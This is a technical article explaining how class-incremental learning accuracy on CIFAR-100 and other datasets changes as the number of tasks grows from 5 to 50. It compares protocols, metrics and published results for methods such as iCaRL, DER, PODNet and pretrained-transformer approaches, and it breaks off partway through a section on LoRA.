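# How class-incremental accuracy falls as the number of tasks grows from 5 to 50, and what the fall measures

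## The setting, the benchmarks and the scores

Class-incremental learning is a machine learning problem in which a classifier receives its classes in successive groups and, after each group, must tell apart all the classes it has seen so far. For example, a program that sorts photographs might learn twenty kinds of object first and twenty more later, when most of the first photographs are no longer available. Each group of classes, with its training images, is called a task (or a step, phase, stage or state), and the classifier trains on one task at a time.

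Experimenters usually make their tasks by splitting up an ordinary dataset, and they choose how many tasks to make. When they split the same 100 classes into 50 tasks instead of 5, most methods score lower, some by 15 points and some by hardly anything. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall comes from damage to the learner, how much from a harder test and how much from the rules of the experiment. Their disagreement depends on details of how the experiments are run and scored.

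### Learning CIFAR-100 a few classes at a time

The usual dataset is CIFAR-100, a collection of colour photographs that Krizhevsky published in 2009. It has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images, and each image is only 32 by 32 pixels. The classes are grouped into 20 broader families, and some classes in the same family, such as beaver, otter and seal, look much alike.

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) named class-incremental learning in *iCaRL* and set three conditions for it. The learner must be able to train on a stream in which different classes appear at different times, it must at any time provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far, and its memory and computation must stay bounded, or grow very slowly, as classes accumulate. The last condition rules out the trivial solution of storing every image and retraining from scratch whenever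 a new class appears.

The same authors found no agreed benchmark and proposed one. They shuffle the 100 classes, split them into batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, and train on one batch at a time. After each batch, they test the classifier on the test images of all the classes it has trained on so far, and no others. A dataset divided this way into tasks that share no classes is called a split benchmark. A random seed sets the class order, and many papers use the same seed. *Class-Incremental Learning*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), follows the convention of using seed 1993.

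Task-incremental learning is a similar but easier setting, because at test time the classifier is also given the task each image comes from. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a learner that trains first on cats and dogs and later on cows and horses. It has to distinguish a cat from a cow only in the class-incremental version.

The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the current images. If those images show only new classes, nothing protects the weight values that the old classes depended on. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network this way on ten batches of ten classes, and by the end it gave every test image a label from the last batch. Such a network can get at most 10%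 of the test right. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured 7.9% for the same procedure on the same kind of split.

The network can be divided into two parts, a backbone and a classifier. The backbone turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features. The classifier holds one weight vector w for each class, computes the product of w and φ(x) as that class's score, and picks the class with the highest score. Each new class adds a weight vector. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that when the backbone changes, the old weight vectors no longer fit the features it produces. Their method therefore doesn't use the weight vectors at test time. It keeps some sample images of each class, computes their features with the current backbone, and averages them. It then assigns a new image to the class whose average is nearest to the image's features. The averages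 change when the backbone does.

Those sample images are the exemplar memory, a small store of old training images that the learner replays while it trains on later tasks. Two rules for sizing it are common. Under a fixed total, usually 2,000 images for CIFAR-100, all the classes so far share the space equally, so each class's share shrinks to 20 images by the time there are 100 classes. Under a fixed quota, usually 20 images per class, the store starts small and grows to 2,000. Douillard, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *PODNet*, point out that both rules end with the same amount of memory but that the quota is much harder for the learner, because the early tasks can't use the full budget. With tasks of two classes, a fixed total of 2,000 has room for every training image of the first two tasks, whereas the quota keeps only 80 of them. Late in a run, the two rules store similar numbers of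 images, and under either one a new class has 500 training images while each old class has about 20. Some methods store no exemplars, for instance where privacy rules forbid keeping the data.

### Equal splits and half-first splits

Most papers use one of two protocols. The equal-split protocol, written B0 for a base of zero classes, gives every task the same number of classes, so splitting CIFAR-100 into 50 tasks puts two classes in each. The half-first protocol, written B50, puts 50 classes in the first task and adds the other 50 in equal steps. Douillard and colleagues adopted it from Hou and colleagues. Training on half the dataset first gives the learner a backbone that helps it later, but also leaves it with 50 old classes to remember from the start.

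The same step count can mean a different number of training phases in different protocols. In the half-first protocol, "50 steps" means 51 phases, one with 50 classes and then 50 with a single class each, because the first phase does not count as a step. In the equal-split protocol, it means 50 phases. Some papers also give the size of the increment, so that Inc10 means ten new classes at a time, and the number of phases then depends on the base as well.

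| Protocol | Label for CIFAR-100 | Training phases | Classes per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-split | B0, 5 steps (Inc20) | 5 | 20 |
| Equal-split | B0, 10 steps (Inc10) | 10 | 10 |
| Equal-split | B0, 20 steps (Inc5) | 20 | 5 |
| Equal-split | B0, 50 steps (Inc2) | 50 | 2 |
| Half-first | B50, 5 steps (Inc10) | 6 | 50, then 10 |
| Half-first | B50, 10 steps (Inc5) | 11 | 50, then 5 |
| Half-first | B50, 25 steps (Inc2) | 26 | 50, then 2 |
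| Half-first | B50, 50 steps (Inc1) | 51 | 50, then 1 |

Masana and colleagues write (50/11) for a first task of 50 classes and 11 tasks in total, which others call B50 with 10 steps. They leave out single-class tasks because several methods compute their training loss only over the classes of the current task, and with one class there is no other class to compare it with.

Both protocols remain in use. *Dual-Mode Low-Rank Learner with Bridge-Prototype Ensemble for Vision-Language Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) includes a half-first test on CIFAR-100 with five steps of ten classes. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses increments of 5, 10 and 20 classes for its long, medium and short sequences, so its long sequence has 20 tasks.

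The memory rule tends to depend on the protocol. Yan, Xie and He (2021), in *DER*, store a fixed total of 2,000 exemplars under the equal-split protocol (B0) and 20 per class under the half-first protocol (B50), following the papers that introduced each protocol. A gap between a B0 score and a B50 score can therefore come from the memory as well as from the split.

### From an accuracy matrix to a single score

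The usual scores are all computed from one matrix. Its entry a(t,k) is the accuracy on the test images of task k after the network has trained on tasks 1 to t. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among the classes of all t tasks, even though the images come only from task k. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced such a matrix in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, for experiments in which the network receives a task label with each image. Class-incremental papers use the same matrix without giving the network that label at test time.

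Averaging a row gives the accuracy on everything learned up to that point:

A(t) = [a(t,1) + a(t,2) + … + a(t,t)] / t

With T tasks in the run, the three standard scores are these:

- Final accuracy = A(T)
- Average incremental accuracy = [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(T)] / T
- Forgetting measure = the mean, over tasks k = 1 to T − 1, of [the highest a(t,k) for t between k and T − 1] − a(T,k)

Here is an invented run with three tasks of equal size, in percent:

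| | Task 1 images | Task 2 images | Task 3 images | Row mean A(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 80 | | 70 |
| After task 3 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 60 |

The final accuracy is 60. The average incremental accuracy is (90 + 70 + 60) / 3, or 73.3. Accuracy fell from 90 to 45 on task 1 and from 80 to 60 on task 2, so the forgetting measure is the mean of 45 and 20, or 32.5 points. Task 3 is excluded because no task came after it.

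When tasks differ in size, each task's accuracy must be weighted by its share of the classes. Suppose the three tasks had 50, 25 and 25 classes, as in a short half-first run. The same bottom row would give 0.5 × 45 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 75, or 56.3. In every half-first run on CIFAR-100, the first task makes up half the final test.

Average incremental accuracy goes back to Rebuffi and colleagues, who wanted to summarize a whole curve in one number, and it is still a primary metric in recent work such as *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025). *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) leaves out A(1) because the first task involves no incremental learning. In the invented run, that lowers the score from 73.3 to 65. Published results show the effect too. For two tasks of 50 classes, Rebuffi and colleagues report 68.6%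 for their method, while Castro and colleagues, running the same method, report 61.8%. Leaving out A(1) lowers the score most when there are few tasks, because A(1) is then a large share of the average, so a decline from 5 tasks to 50 looks smaller under Castro's convention than under the original one.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) introduced the forgetting measure in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. They measure the loss from the highest earlier accuracy because accuracy on a task sometimes rises before it falls. In their example, a task scores 0.7 when first learned, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their measure gives a loss of 0.3, while the older backward-transfer score of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, which starts from the first value, gives a loss of 0.2. Masana and colleagues chose not to use the forgetting measure as a main score for class-incremental learning because a(t,k)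 also drops when new classes merely add to the possible answers.

### The joint-training bound

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without an estimate of what the same network could reach under ideal conditions. Experimenters get this estimate by training the network on all the images from all the classes so far at once. They call the resulting accuracy the joint-training bound and treat it as a ceiling, though it is not a proven limit and a method could beat it.

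The bound depends on the network, so the gap between a method and its bound is meaningful only when both use the same network. The bound must also be calculated in the same way as the method's score. Rebuffi and colleagues report 68.6% for their network after joint training on all 100 classes. Their method's average incremental accuracy with two tasks of 50 classes is also 68.6%, but the method has not matched joint training, because that average includes a test on only 50 classes.

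A fair comparison requires a joint-training result for every phase, averaged in the same way. Masana and colleagues train such a baseline, retraining at each task on all the data so far. Yan and colleagues report a joint-training bound on average incremental accuracy of 80.4% for 5 tasks and 81.7% for 50 in the equal-split protocol. The bound rises slightly with more tasks, presumably because a 50-task run includes more tests with very few classes. It therefore does not explain why other methods score lower with 50 tasks than with 5.

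### What "more tasks" can mean

"Accuracy falls as the number of tasks grows" can describe three different comparisons, and people slide from one to another easily.

One comparison is between points within a single run. The accuracy curve of a 50-task run on CIFAR-100 nearly always slopes downward, but the test changes along the way. The network chooses among 10 classes after task 5 and among 100 after task 50, so the accuracy of blind guessing falls from 10% to 1%.

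Another is a longer stream that keeps adding classes. Van de Ven and colleagues allow for an endless data stream, which is the case that matters most for a system in continuous use. Tasks can stay the same size while the total number of classes grows past 100 to 1,000 or more. The final test gets harder with every task, and resources eventually run out. Rebuffi and colleagues observe that each class needs at least one exemplar and one weight vector, so a fixed store of 2,000 images could serve at most 2,000 classes.

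The comparison between 5 tasks and 50 is mainly of a third kind, in which the same 100 classes are divided into smaller groups. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes the equivalent for data that arrive in time order, where dividing the same stream differently produces different numbers of tasks. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy is directly comparable between the 5-task and 50-task runs because both final tests use the same 10,000 images and the same 100 possible answers. Average incremental accuracy is less comparable because the tests it averages cover 60 classes on average in the 5-task run and 51 in the 50-task run.

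The number of tasks changes the training that comes before that test. After learning its first classes, the network goes through four more rounds of training in a 5-task run and 49 in a 50-task run. Each round also covers fewer classes in the longer run, so the network has fewer chances to compare classes directly. With 5 equal tasks, 950 of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 classes share a task, so the network trains on the full image sets of both classes together. With 50 equal tasks, only 50 pairs do, and the network sees the other pairs together only through exemplars or not at all. The difference is much smaller in the half-first protocol, because its opening task contains 1,225 pairs. Going from 5 steps to 50 in that protocol reduces the number of pairs that share a task only from 1,450 to 1,225.

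## Published results for networks trained from scratch

Papers on networks trained from scratch still copy many of their baseline scores from *DER* (Yan et al., 2021), which compares its own method with five earlier ones on CIFAR-100, split into 5, 10, 20 or 50 equal tasks. Every method stored 2,000 exemplars and used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with 11.2 million parameters. The scores are average incremental accuracy in percent, over three class orders.

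| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | Fall from 5 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-training bound | 80.40 | 80.41 | 81.49 | 81.74 | rises 1.34 |
| iCaRL | 71.14 | 65.27 | 61.20 | 56.08 | 15.06 |
| UCIR | 62.77 | 58.66 | 58.17 | 56.86 | 5.91 |
| BiC | 73.10 | 68.80 | 66.48 | 62.09 | 11.01 |
| WA | 72.81 | 69.46 | 67.33 | 64.32 | 8.49 |
| PODNet | 66.70 | 58.03 | 53.97 | 51.19 | 15.51 |
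| DER without pruning | 76.80 | 75.36 | 74.09 | 72.41 | 4.39 |
| DER | 75.55 | 74.64 | 73.98 | 72.05 | 3.50 |

With the same data, network and memory, the fall ranges from 3.5 to 15.5 points across methods. A small fall doesn't always mean a method is accurate. UCIR loses less than the other earlier methods, but it is about ten points behind BiC and WA at 5 tasks and still behind both at 50. Its 50-task score also varied a lot between class orders, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

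Average incremental accuracy favors long runs because they include many early tests on few classes. *DPFormer* (Huang, Chang and Huang, 2025) reports both this average and final accuracy, and final accuracy falls faster as the number of tasks grows.

| Method | Final, 10 tasks | Final, 20 tasks | Final, 50 tasks | Fall in final, 10 to 50 | Fall in average, 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 50.74 | 43.75 | 36.62 | 14.12 | 9.19 |
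| UCIR | 43.39 | 40.63 | 37.09 | 6.30 | 1.80 |
| BiC | 53.54 | 47.02 | 41.04 | 12.50 | 6.71 |
| WA | 53.78 | 47.31 | 42.14 | 11.64 | 5.14 |
| PODNet | 41.05 | 35.02 | 32.99 | 8.06 | 6.84 |
| DER without pruning | 65.22 | 62.48 | 59.08 | 6.14 | 2.95 |

At 50 tasks, Yan and colleagues report a final accuracy of 42.75% for the best earlier method and 58.66% for DER. *DRDN* (2026), a paper on image transformers, gives iCaRL's final accuracy at 5 tasks as 59.71%. So between 5 tasks and 50, iCaRL's final accuracy falls by 23 points, while its average accuracy falls by 15.

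The size of the network also affects how steeply accuracy falls. Most earlier papers used a modified ResNet-32 with 0.46 million parameters. The published iCaRL scores for this network fall 10.2 points, from 67.20 at 5 tasks to 57.00 at 50. At 50 tasks it is slightly ahead of the ResNet-18, which has 24 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different implementations.

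### How the methods work and why their slopes differ

All six methods replay exemplars. iCaRL, the method of Rebuffi and colleagues, adds knowledge distillation to the nearest-mean classification described earlier. Before each new task, it keeps a frozen copy of the current network. During training, both networks process every image, and the live network incurs a penalty when its outputs for the old classes differ from the copy's. Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks*, give the general form of the loss:

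loss = λ × (classification error) + (1 − λ) × (distillation error)

distillation error = − Σ p_old(j) × log p_new(j), summed over the old classes j

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the copy and the live network assign to class j, softened by a temperature setting. Each copy is only as good as the network it came from, so a mistake from the first update passes into every later one, as Belouadah and colleagues point out. A 50-task run has far more of these updates than a 5-task run, which is consistent with iCaRL's steep drop in accuracy.

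UCIR, by Hou and colleagues, also corrects an imbalance in the classifier. Because new classes have far more training images than old ones, their weight vectors grow longer and produce higher scores for almost any image. This is the main source of task-recency bias, the tendency to favour the newest classes. UCIR rescales all weight and feature vectors to length one, so that scores depend only on the angle between them. It also penalises changes in the direction of an image's features from the old network to the new one, and pushes the features of old and new classes apart.

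Hou and colleagues multiply UCIR's penalty on changing features by the square root of (classes seen so far / classes in the current task). When a run reaches 100 classes, that factor is 2.2 if the last task had 20 classes and 7.1 if it had two. Tasks with fewer classes therefore keep the network closer to its earlier state, which limits both forgetting and learning. UCIR's low, flat line in the equal-split results is what one would expect from a network that changes little.

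BiC, by Wu and colleagues, distils much as iCaRL does and then corrects the bias in a separate stage. It freezes the network and replaces each new-class score s with αs + β, fitting α and β on held-out images. Some of those images must come from old classes, so BiC takes them from the exemplar memory. WA, by Zhao and colleagues, needs no held-out images, because it multiplies the new classes' weight vectors by a single ratio, the average length of the old vectors divided by the average length of the new ones. BiC is 0.3 points ahead of WA at 5 tasks and 2.2 behind at 50, and its need for held-out images is a likely reason it falls behind. Both corrections act on the classifier, so neither stops the backbone from drifting during the 49 updates of a 50-task run.

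PODNet, by Douillard and colleagues, tries to limit that drift. It compares the old and new networks at several depths rather than only at the output. At each depth it sums the activations along the image's width and, separately, along its height, and penalises differences between the two networks' sums. Comparing sums rather than single pixels still lets the activations change somewhat. A second penalty keeps the final features close to the old ones. Both penalties grow with the same square-root factor as UCIR's. PODNet also gives each class ten weight vectors instead of one, so that the network can still recognise a class after some change in its features.

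DER avoids drift by never changing a feature extractor after its task is over. For each new task it does the following:

1. It freezes every extractor it has built so far.
2. It adds a new ResNet-18, which starts from the weights of the most recent extractor.
3. It joins the features from all the extractors into one long list and trains the new extractor, with a classifier on top, on the new images and the exemplars. An extra classifier, with one output for each new class and a single output for all old classes together, pushes the new extractor to learn something the others lack.
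4. It discards the classifier's weights and retrains the classifier on a sample with equal numbers of images per class.

In Yan and colleagues' 10-task run of DER, the added extractors raised final accuracy from 40.81% to 63.07%, and the extra classifier raised it to 65.34%. DER still loses accuracy as the number of tasks grows. Its frozen extractors don't change, but the classifier still has to relate classes from different tasks through the exemplars.

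The drawback of DER is that, without pruning, it keeps one ResNet-18 for every task, which averages 285.6 million parameters over a 50-task run and reaches 561 million by the end. Pruning removes channels that the new extractor doesn't need. This cuts the average to 10.15 million, less than a single ResNet-18, and lowers accuracy by 0.36 points. The final network then takes little compute to run, but a 50-task run still requires training 50 extractors that each start at full size. The pruned network also keeps growing with the number of tasks, and pruning strength is another setting to choose.

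### PODNet leads under one protocol and trails under the other

PODNet's last place in the 2021 comparison is odd, because its designers built it for long runs of small tasks. Douillard and colleagues had tested it a year earlier under the half-first protocol, with ResNet-32 and 20 exemplars per class. These are their average incremental accuracies over three class orders:

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | Fall from 5 to 50 |
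|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 58.08 | 53.78 | 50.60 | 44.20 | 13.88 |
| BiC | 56.86 | 53.21 | 48.96 | 47.09 | 9.77 |
| UCIR | 64.01 | 61.22 | 57.57 | 49.30 | 14.71 |
| PODNet, own classifier | 64.83 | 63.19 | 60.72 | 57.98 | 6.85 |
| PODNet, nearest-mean classifier | 64.48 | 64.03 | 62.71 | 61.40 | 3.08 |

PODNet barely leads UCIR at 5 steps but leads it by 8.7 points at 50, or by 12.1 with the nearest-mean classifier. UCIR's accuracy falls the fastest here as steps are added, whereas under equal splits it fell the slowest of the earlier methods.

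The two sets of results come from different laboratories and different backbones, but that isn't what reverses the order. Yan and colleagues ran both protocols themselves on ResNet-18, and the order changes within their own results. With 10 steps in each protocol:

| Method | Equal split | Half first |
|---|---|---|
| WA | 69.46 | 57.86 |
| BiC | 68.80 | 60.25 |
| iCaRL | 65.27 | 58.59 |
| UCIR | 58.66 | 59.92 |
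| PODNet | 58.03 | 64.04 |
| DER without pruning | 75.36 | 72.81 |

Among the five earlier methods, PODNet goes from last to first and WA from first to last. DER leads in both columns.

The protocols also differ in their memory rule, but a test by Douillard and colleagues largely rules this out as the reason for PODNet's lead. They reran the half-first protocol with a fixed total of 2,000 exemplars, as in equal-split runs, and PODNet still led at 50 steps, with 61.87 against 55.20 for UCIR and 48.44 for BiC.

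The size of the first task matters more. In another experiment from the same paper, the first task had 10 classes instead of 50, and the remaining classes were added one at a time. PODNet's accuracy fell from 57.98 to 44.95 and UCIR's from 49.30 to 43.25, which cut PODNet's lead from 8.7 points to 1.7. Penalizing changes to the network's earlier features works well when those features were learned from 50 classes, but features learned from 10 are less worth preserving, and the penalty hinders learning better ones.

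PODNet's equal-split results are consistent with a poor starting backbone hurting its accuracy. Its gap to WA widens from 6 points at 5 tasks, where the first task has 20 classes, to about 13 at 20 and 50 tasks. UCIR's gap to WA does not widen in the same way, so a poor starting backbone can't fully explain the results of both methods. A claim that a method "handles long sequences" needs to include the protocol used to test it.

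### Smaller memories and other datasets

CIFAR-100 is a small dataset, and 2,000 exemplars are 4% of its training images. Belouadah and colleagues also tested larger datasets and smaller memories. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on three datasets of 1,000 classes each: ILSVRC (the standard ImageNet collection of objects), VGGFACE2 (faces) and LANDMARKS (famous places). At 10 tasks they tried memories of 2%, 1% and 0.5% of the training images. At 20 and 50 tasks they tried only 0.5%, which for CIFAR-100 is 250 images, or two or three per class after the last task.

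These scores aren't comparable with those above because they are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, and because the average leaves out the first task. The table includes the nearest-mean version of UCIR and a simple method that performed best overall. The simple method fine-tunes the network on new images and exemplars without distillation, then multiplies each class's probability by the total number of training images divided by the number in that class, which favours the rare old classes.

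| Dataset and method | 10 tasks, 2% | 10 tasks, 1% | 10 tasks, 0.5% | 20 tasks, 0.5% | 50 tasks, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC: iCaRL | 79.3 | 76.5 | 71.0 | 55.9 | 45.0 |
| ILSVRC: UCIR | 80.5 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 66.3 |
| ILSVRC: BiC | 85.5 | 82.8 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 63.9 |
| ILSVRC: rescaled fine-tuning | 84.3 | 82.1 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 71.2 |
| VGGFACE2: iCaRL | 96.0 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 88.5 | 78.2 |
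| VGGFACE2: UCIR | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 87.9 |
| VGGFACE2: BiC | 97.3 | 96.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 85.3 |
| VGGFACE2: rescaled fine-tuning | 97.2 | 96.3 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| LANDMARKS: iCaRL | 95.1 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| LANDMARKS: UCIR | 95.4 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| LANDMARKS: BiC | 97.9 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.7 | 90.5 |
| LANDMARKS: rescaled fine-tuning | 97.2 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 90.7 |
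| CIFAR-100: iCaRL | 66.5 | 56.1 | 47.9 | 35.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100: UCIR | 82.6 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 69.0 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-100: BiC | 88.8 | 87.6 | 83.5 | 50.5 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-100: rescaled fine-tuning | 86.4 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 71.4 | 57.9 |

Joint training reaches 92.3% on ILSVRC, about 99% on the face and landmark datasets and 91.2% on CIFAR-100. In 15 of the 16 rows, all but iCaRL on CIFAR-100, going from 10 tasks to 50 lowers accuracy more than cutting the memory to a quarter does. Accuracy falls less on the face and landmark datasets than on the everyday-object datasets, though it also starts close to 100%.

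BiC falls from 83.5 to 19.6 on CIFAR-100, the most striking result in the study. Belouadah and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of held-out images, which BiC needs to fit its correction, because a memory of 250 exemplars leaves too few of them. On the larger datasets, where 0.5% of the training set is thousands of images, BiC declines much like the other methods.

More tasks do not always lower accuracy. On ILSVRC, fine-tuning with exemplars and no rescaling scores 65.9 at 10 tasks, 69.4 at 20 and 64.3 at 50. The rise from 10 to 20 tasks may occur because each task has fewer new images to outweigh the same 5,000 exemplars.

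Without exemplars, distillation alone scores 79.5 on CIFAR-100 at 10 tasks and 39.0 at 50, and plain fine-tuning scores 21.3, 13.6 and 7.1 on the face dataset at 10, 20 and 50 tasks. The fine-tuning scores are almost exactly what a network would get if it recognised every class of the newest task and nothing else. The newest task makes up 1/t of the test after task t, and averaging 1/t from the second task to the last gives 21.4, 13.7 and 7.1. The fine-tuning score therefore falls by two-thirds between 10 and 50 tasks even though the network forgets all earlier tasks at every step in all three runs.

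### Results since 2021

DER's steady accuracy prompted attempts to match it without a growing network. FOSTER (2022) adds and trains a second extractor for each new task, then uses distillation to compress the two into one network of the original size. In *Feature Expansion and enhanced Compression for Class Incremental Learning*, Ferdinand, Clement and colleagues (2024) introduced FECIL, which improves the compression step by pasting patches of stored old images into the new ones.

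The other main line of work uses transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. DyTox+ reuses one transformer for all tasks and adds a small learned vector and a new classifier for each task. DPFormer (Huang et al.) stores one learned vector for each class and each task, selects the closest ones for every image, and uses a single classifier for all classes. The scores below are for equal splits of CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars, with average accuracy first and final accuracy second.

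| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER without pruning (2021) | 75.36 / 65.22 | 74.09 / 62.48 | 72.41 / 59.08 |
| FOSTER (2022) | 75.19 / 62.08 | 72.36 / 57.67 | not reported |
| DyTox+ (2022) | 75.54 / 62.06 | 75.04 / 60.03 | 74.35 / 57.09 |
| FECIL (2024) | 77.49 / 66.10 | 75.00 / 60.41 | not reported |
| DPFormer (2025) | 78.14 / 69.57 | 76.34 / 65.62 | 74.68 / 61.14 |

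DPFormer's final accuracy is 4.4 points higher than the unpruned DER's at 10 tasks and 2.1 points higher at 50, so it falls more than DER's between 10 and 50 tasks. At 50 tasks DPFormer has 10.65 million parameters and DER has 561 million. FECIL beats DER at 10 tasks but falls behind it at 20, which Ferdinand and colleagues attribute to DER's freedom to keep growing. A method that compresses after every task also has more chances to lose something in a longer run.

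Training recipes have also changed. Huang and colleagues train for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and blend pairs of images as augmentation, while DER trains each extractor for about 170 epochs. Newer papers mostly copy their scores for older methods from earlier papers. iCaRL's averages in *DRDN* match the 2021 ResNet-18 scores to two decimal places, although the table's heading describes transformers, and Ferdinand and colleagues reprint the joint-training bound with its values shifted by one column. Some of the apparent progress since 2021 therefore comes from better training, and measuring how much would require rerunning the old methods.

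Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *Merge and Bound*, provide the most recent results that reach 50 steps under the half-first protocol. Their technique, M&B, can be added to existing methods. It starts each task from the average of all earlier networks' weights, limits how far training can move from that point, and averages several snapshots taken during the task. They tested it on PODNet, FOSTER and AFC, a 2022 distillation method.

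| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | Fall from 5 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PODNet (rerun) | 64.83 | 62.75 | 60.73 | 58.37 | 6.46 |
| PODNet with M&B | 67.69 | 66.49 | 64.93 | 63.29 | 4.40 |
| AFC | 66.11 | 64.77 | 63.68 | 61.94 | 4.17 |
| AFC with M&B | 67.96 | 67.10 | 66.12 | 65.38 | 2.58 |
| FOSTER | 72.23 | 69.12 | 65.45 | 59.60 | 12.63 |
| FOSTER with M&B | 73.03 | 70.58 | 66.79 | 62.47 | 10.56 |

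The best method at 5 steps is not the best at 50. FOSTER is six points ahead of AFC at 5 steps but two behind at 50, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity in its network. AFC with M&B loses only 2.6 points between 5 and 50 steps, partly because it learns new classes less well. Removing the averaging across tasks raised accuracy on new classes from 59.35 to 62.74 but lowered overall accuracy from 65.38 to 61.81.

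These small drops in accuracy also depend on storing 20 exemplars per class. With one exemplar per class, the accuracy of AFC with M&B falls from 53.41% at 5 steps to 35.25% at 50, and that of PODNet alone falls from 43.70% to 14.78%.

The two from-scratch papers from 2026 stop well short of 50 tasks. *REDAR* (2026) covers the half-first protocol at 2, 5 and 10 steps. Its new method scores 61.53 at 10 steps, compared with 61.24 for UCIR, a 2019 method. Published scores for the same method also vary widely. At 10 half-first steps, iCaRL scores 45.40 in *REDAR*, 53.78 in the results of Douillard and colleagues and 58.59 in those of Yan and colleagues. This spread is about as large as the declines that the methods in these papers are meant to reduce.

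*DRDN* reports results for up to 20 tasks under equal splits and up to 10 under half-first. At 10 half-first steps, its transformer averages 71.02 with 10.8 million parameters, slightly below the 72.45 that pruned DER reached in 2021 with an average of 8.8 million. The comparison excludes methods such as EASE and InfLoRA because they start from a pretrained network.

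## Published results for pretrained models, up to 100 tasks

The networks in the last section started from random weights, so they had to learn both useful features and the classes from the same small tasks. Since about 2022, most work on class-incremental learning has instead started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of 14.2 million images in about 21,000 classes. The usual choice is ViT-B/16, which has 12 transformer blocks and splits images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its features already separate many kinds of object, so a method can freeze the backbone and train only a small add-on and a classifier. Freezing the backbone keeps it from drifting as tasks are added, and most methods of this kind store no old images.

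Pretrained models have a large advantage. On CIFAR-100 in ten equal tasks, *LoRA Subtraction for Drift-Resistant Space in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) gives final accuracies between 82% and 89% for nine methods that replay no old images. DPFormer, trained from scratch with 2,000 exemplars, reached 69.57%.

Accuracy still falls as tasks are added. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SR²-LoRA*, fine-tuned a pretrained transformer task by task with LoRA, a small trainable update to the weights, and no protection against forgetting. They did this on CIFAR-100 and on three datasets of 200 classes: CUB-200 (bird species), ImageNet-R (artistic versions of ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-A (photographs that standard ImageNet classifiers get wrong). These are final accuracies over three seeds:

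| Dataset | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | Fall from 5 to 50 | Same fall with SR²-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.21 | 79.94 | 73.23 | 59.73 | 24.48 | 3.14 |
| CUB-200 | 75.47 | 67.40 | 47.06 | 38.08 | 37.39 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.78 | 64.66 | 56.71 | 44.40 | 28.38 | 6.87 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.06 | 36.56 | 26.13 | 19.93 | 26.13 | 6.19 |

SR²-LoRA, the paper's own method, compares how similar the features of different layers are to one another in the old and new models, and penalises changes in those similarities during training. So the decline in accuracy depends heavily on what a method trains and what it keeps from changing.

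### What each family of methods trains

Prompt methods keep the pretrained transformer frozen and add a prompt to its input, a short list of learned vectors that it processes alongside the image patches. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) introduced L2P, which keeps a pool of prompts, each with a learned key. The frozen network first computes a feature vector for the image, L2P picks the prompts whose keys are closest to it, and the network then processes the image again with those prompts attached. *DualPrompt* (2022) uses one general prompt for all tasks and an expert prompt for each task, which it picks by key at test time. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) mixes prompt components using weights that depend on the image, instead of selecting individual prompts. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained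 Models*, point out that all three keep updating the parameters that match images to prompts, so they can stop retrieving the right prompts for old classes.

Adapter methods insert small trainable layers into the transformer blocks. EASE, from *Expandable Subspace Ensemble for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2024), adds an adapter to every block for every task. Lou, Fu and Yu (2026) found in *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* that EASE had added 196 million parameters after 100 tasks and took about 44 times as long as L2P at test time. SEMA, from *Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning* (2024), adds an adapter only when the incoming images differ enough from earlier ones, so it grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

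LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. After t tasks the weights are

W(t) = W(0) + B(1)A(1) + B(2)A(2) + … + B(t)A(t)

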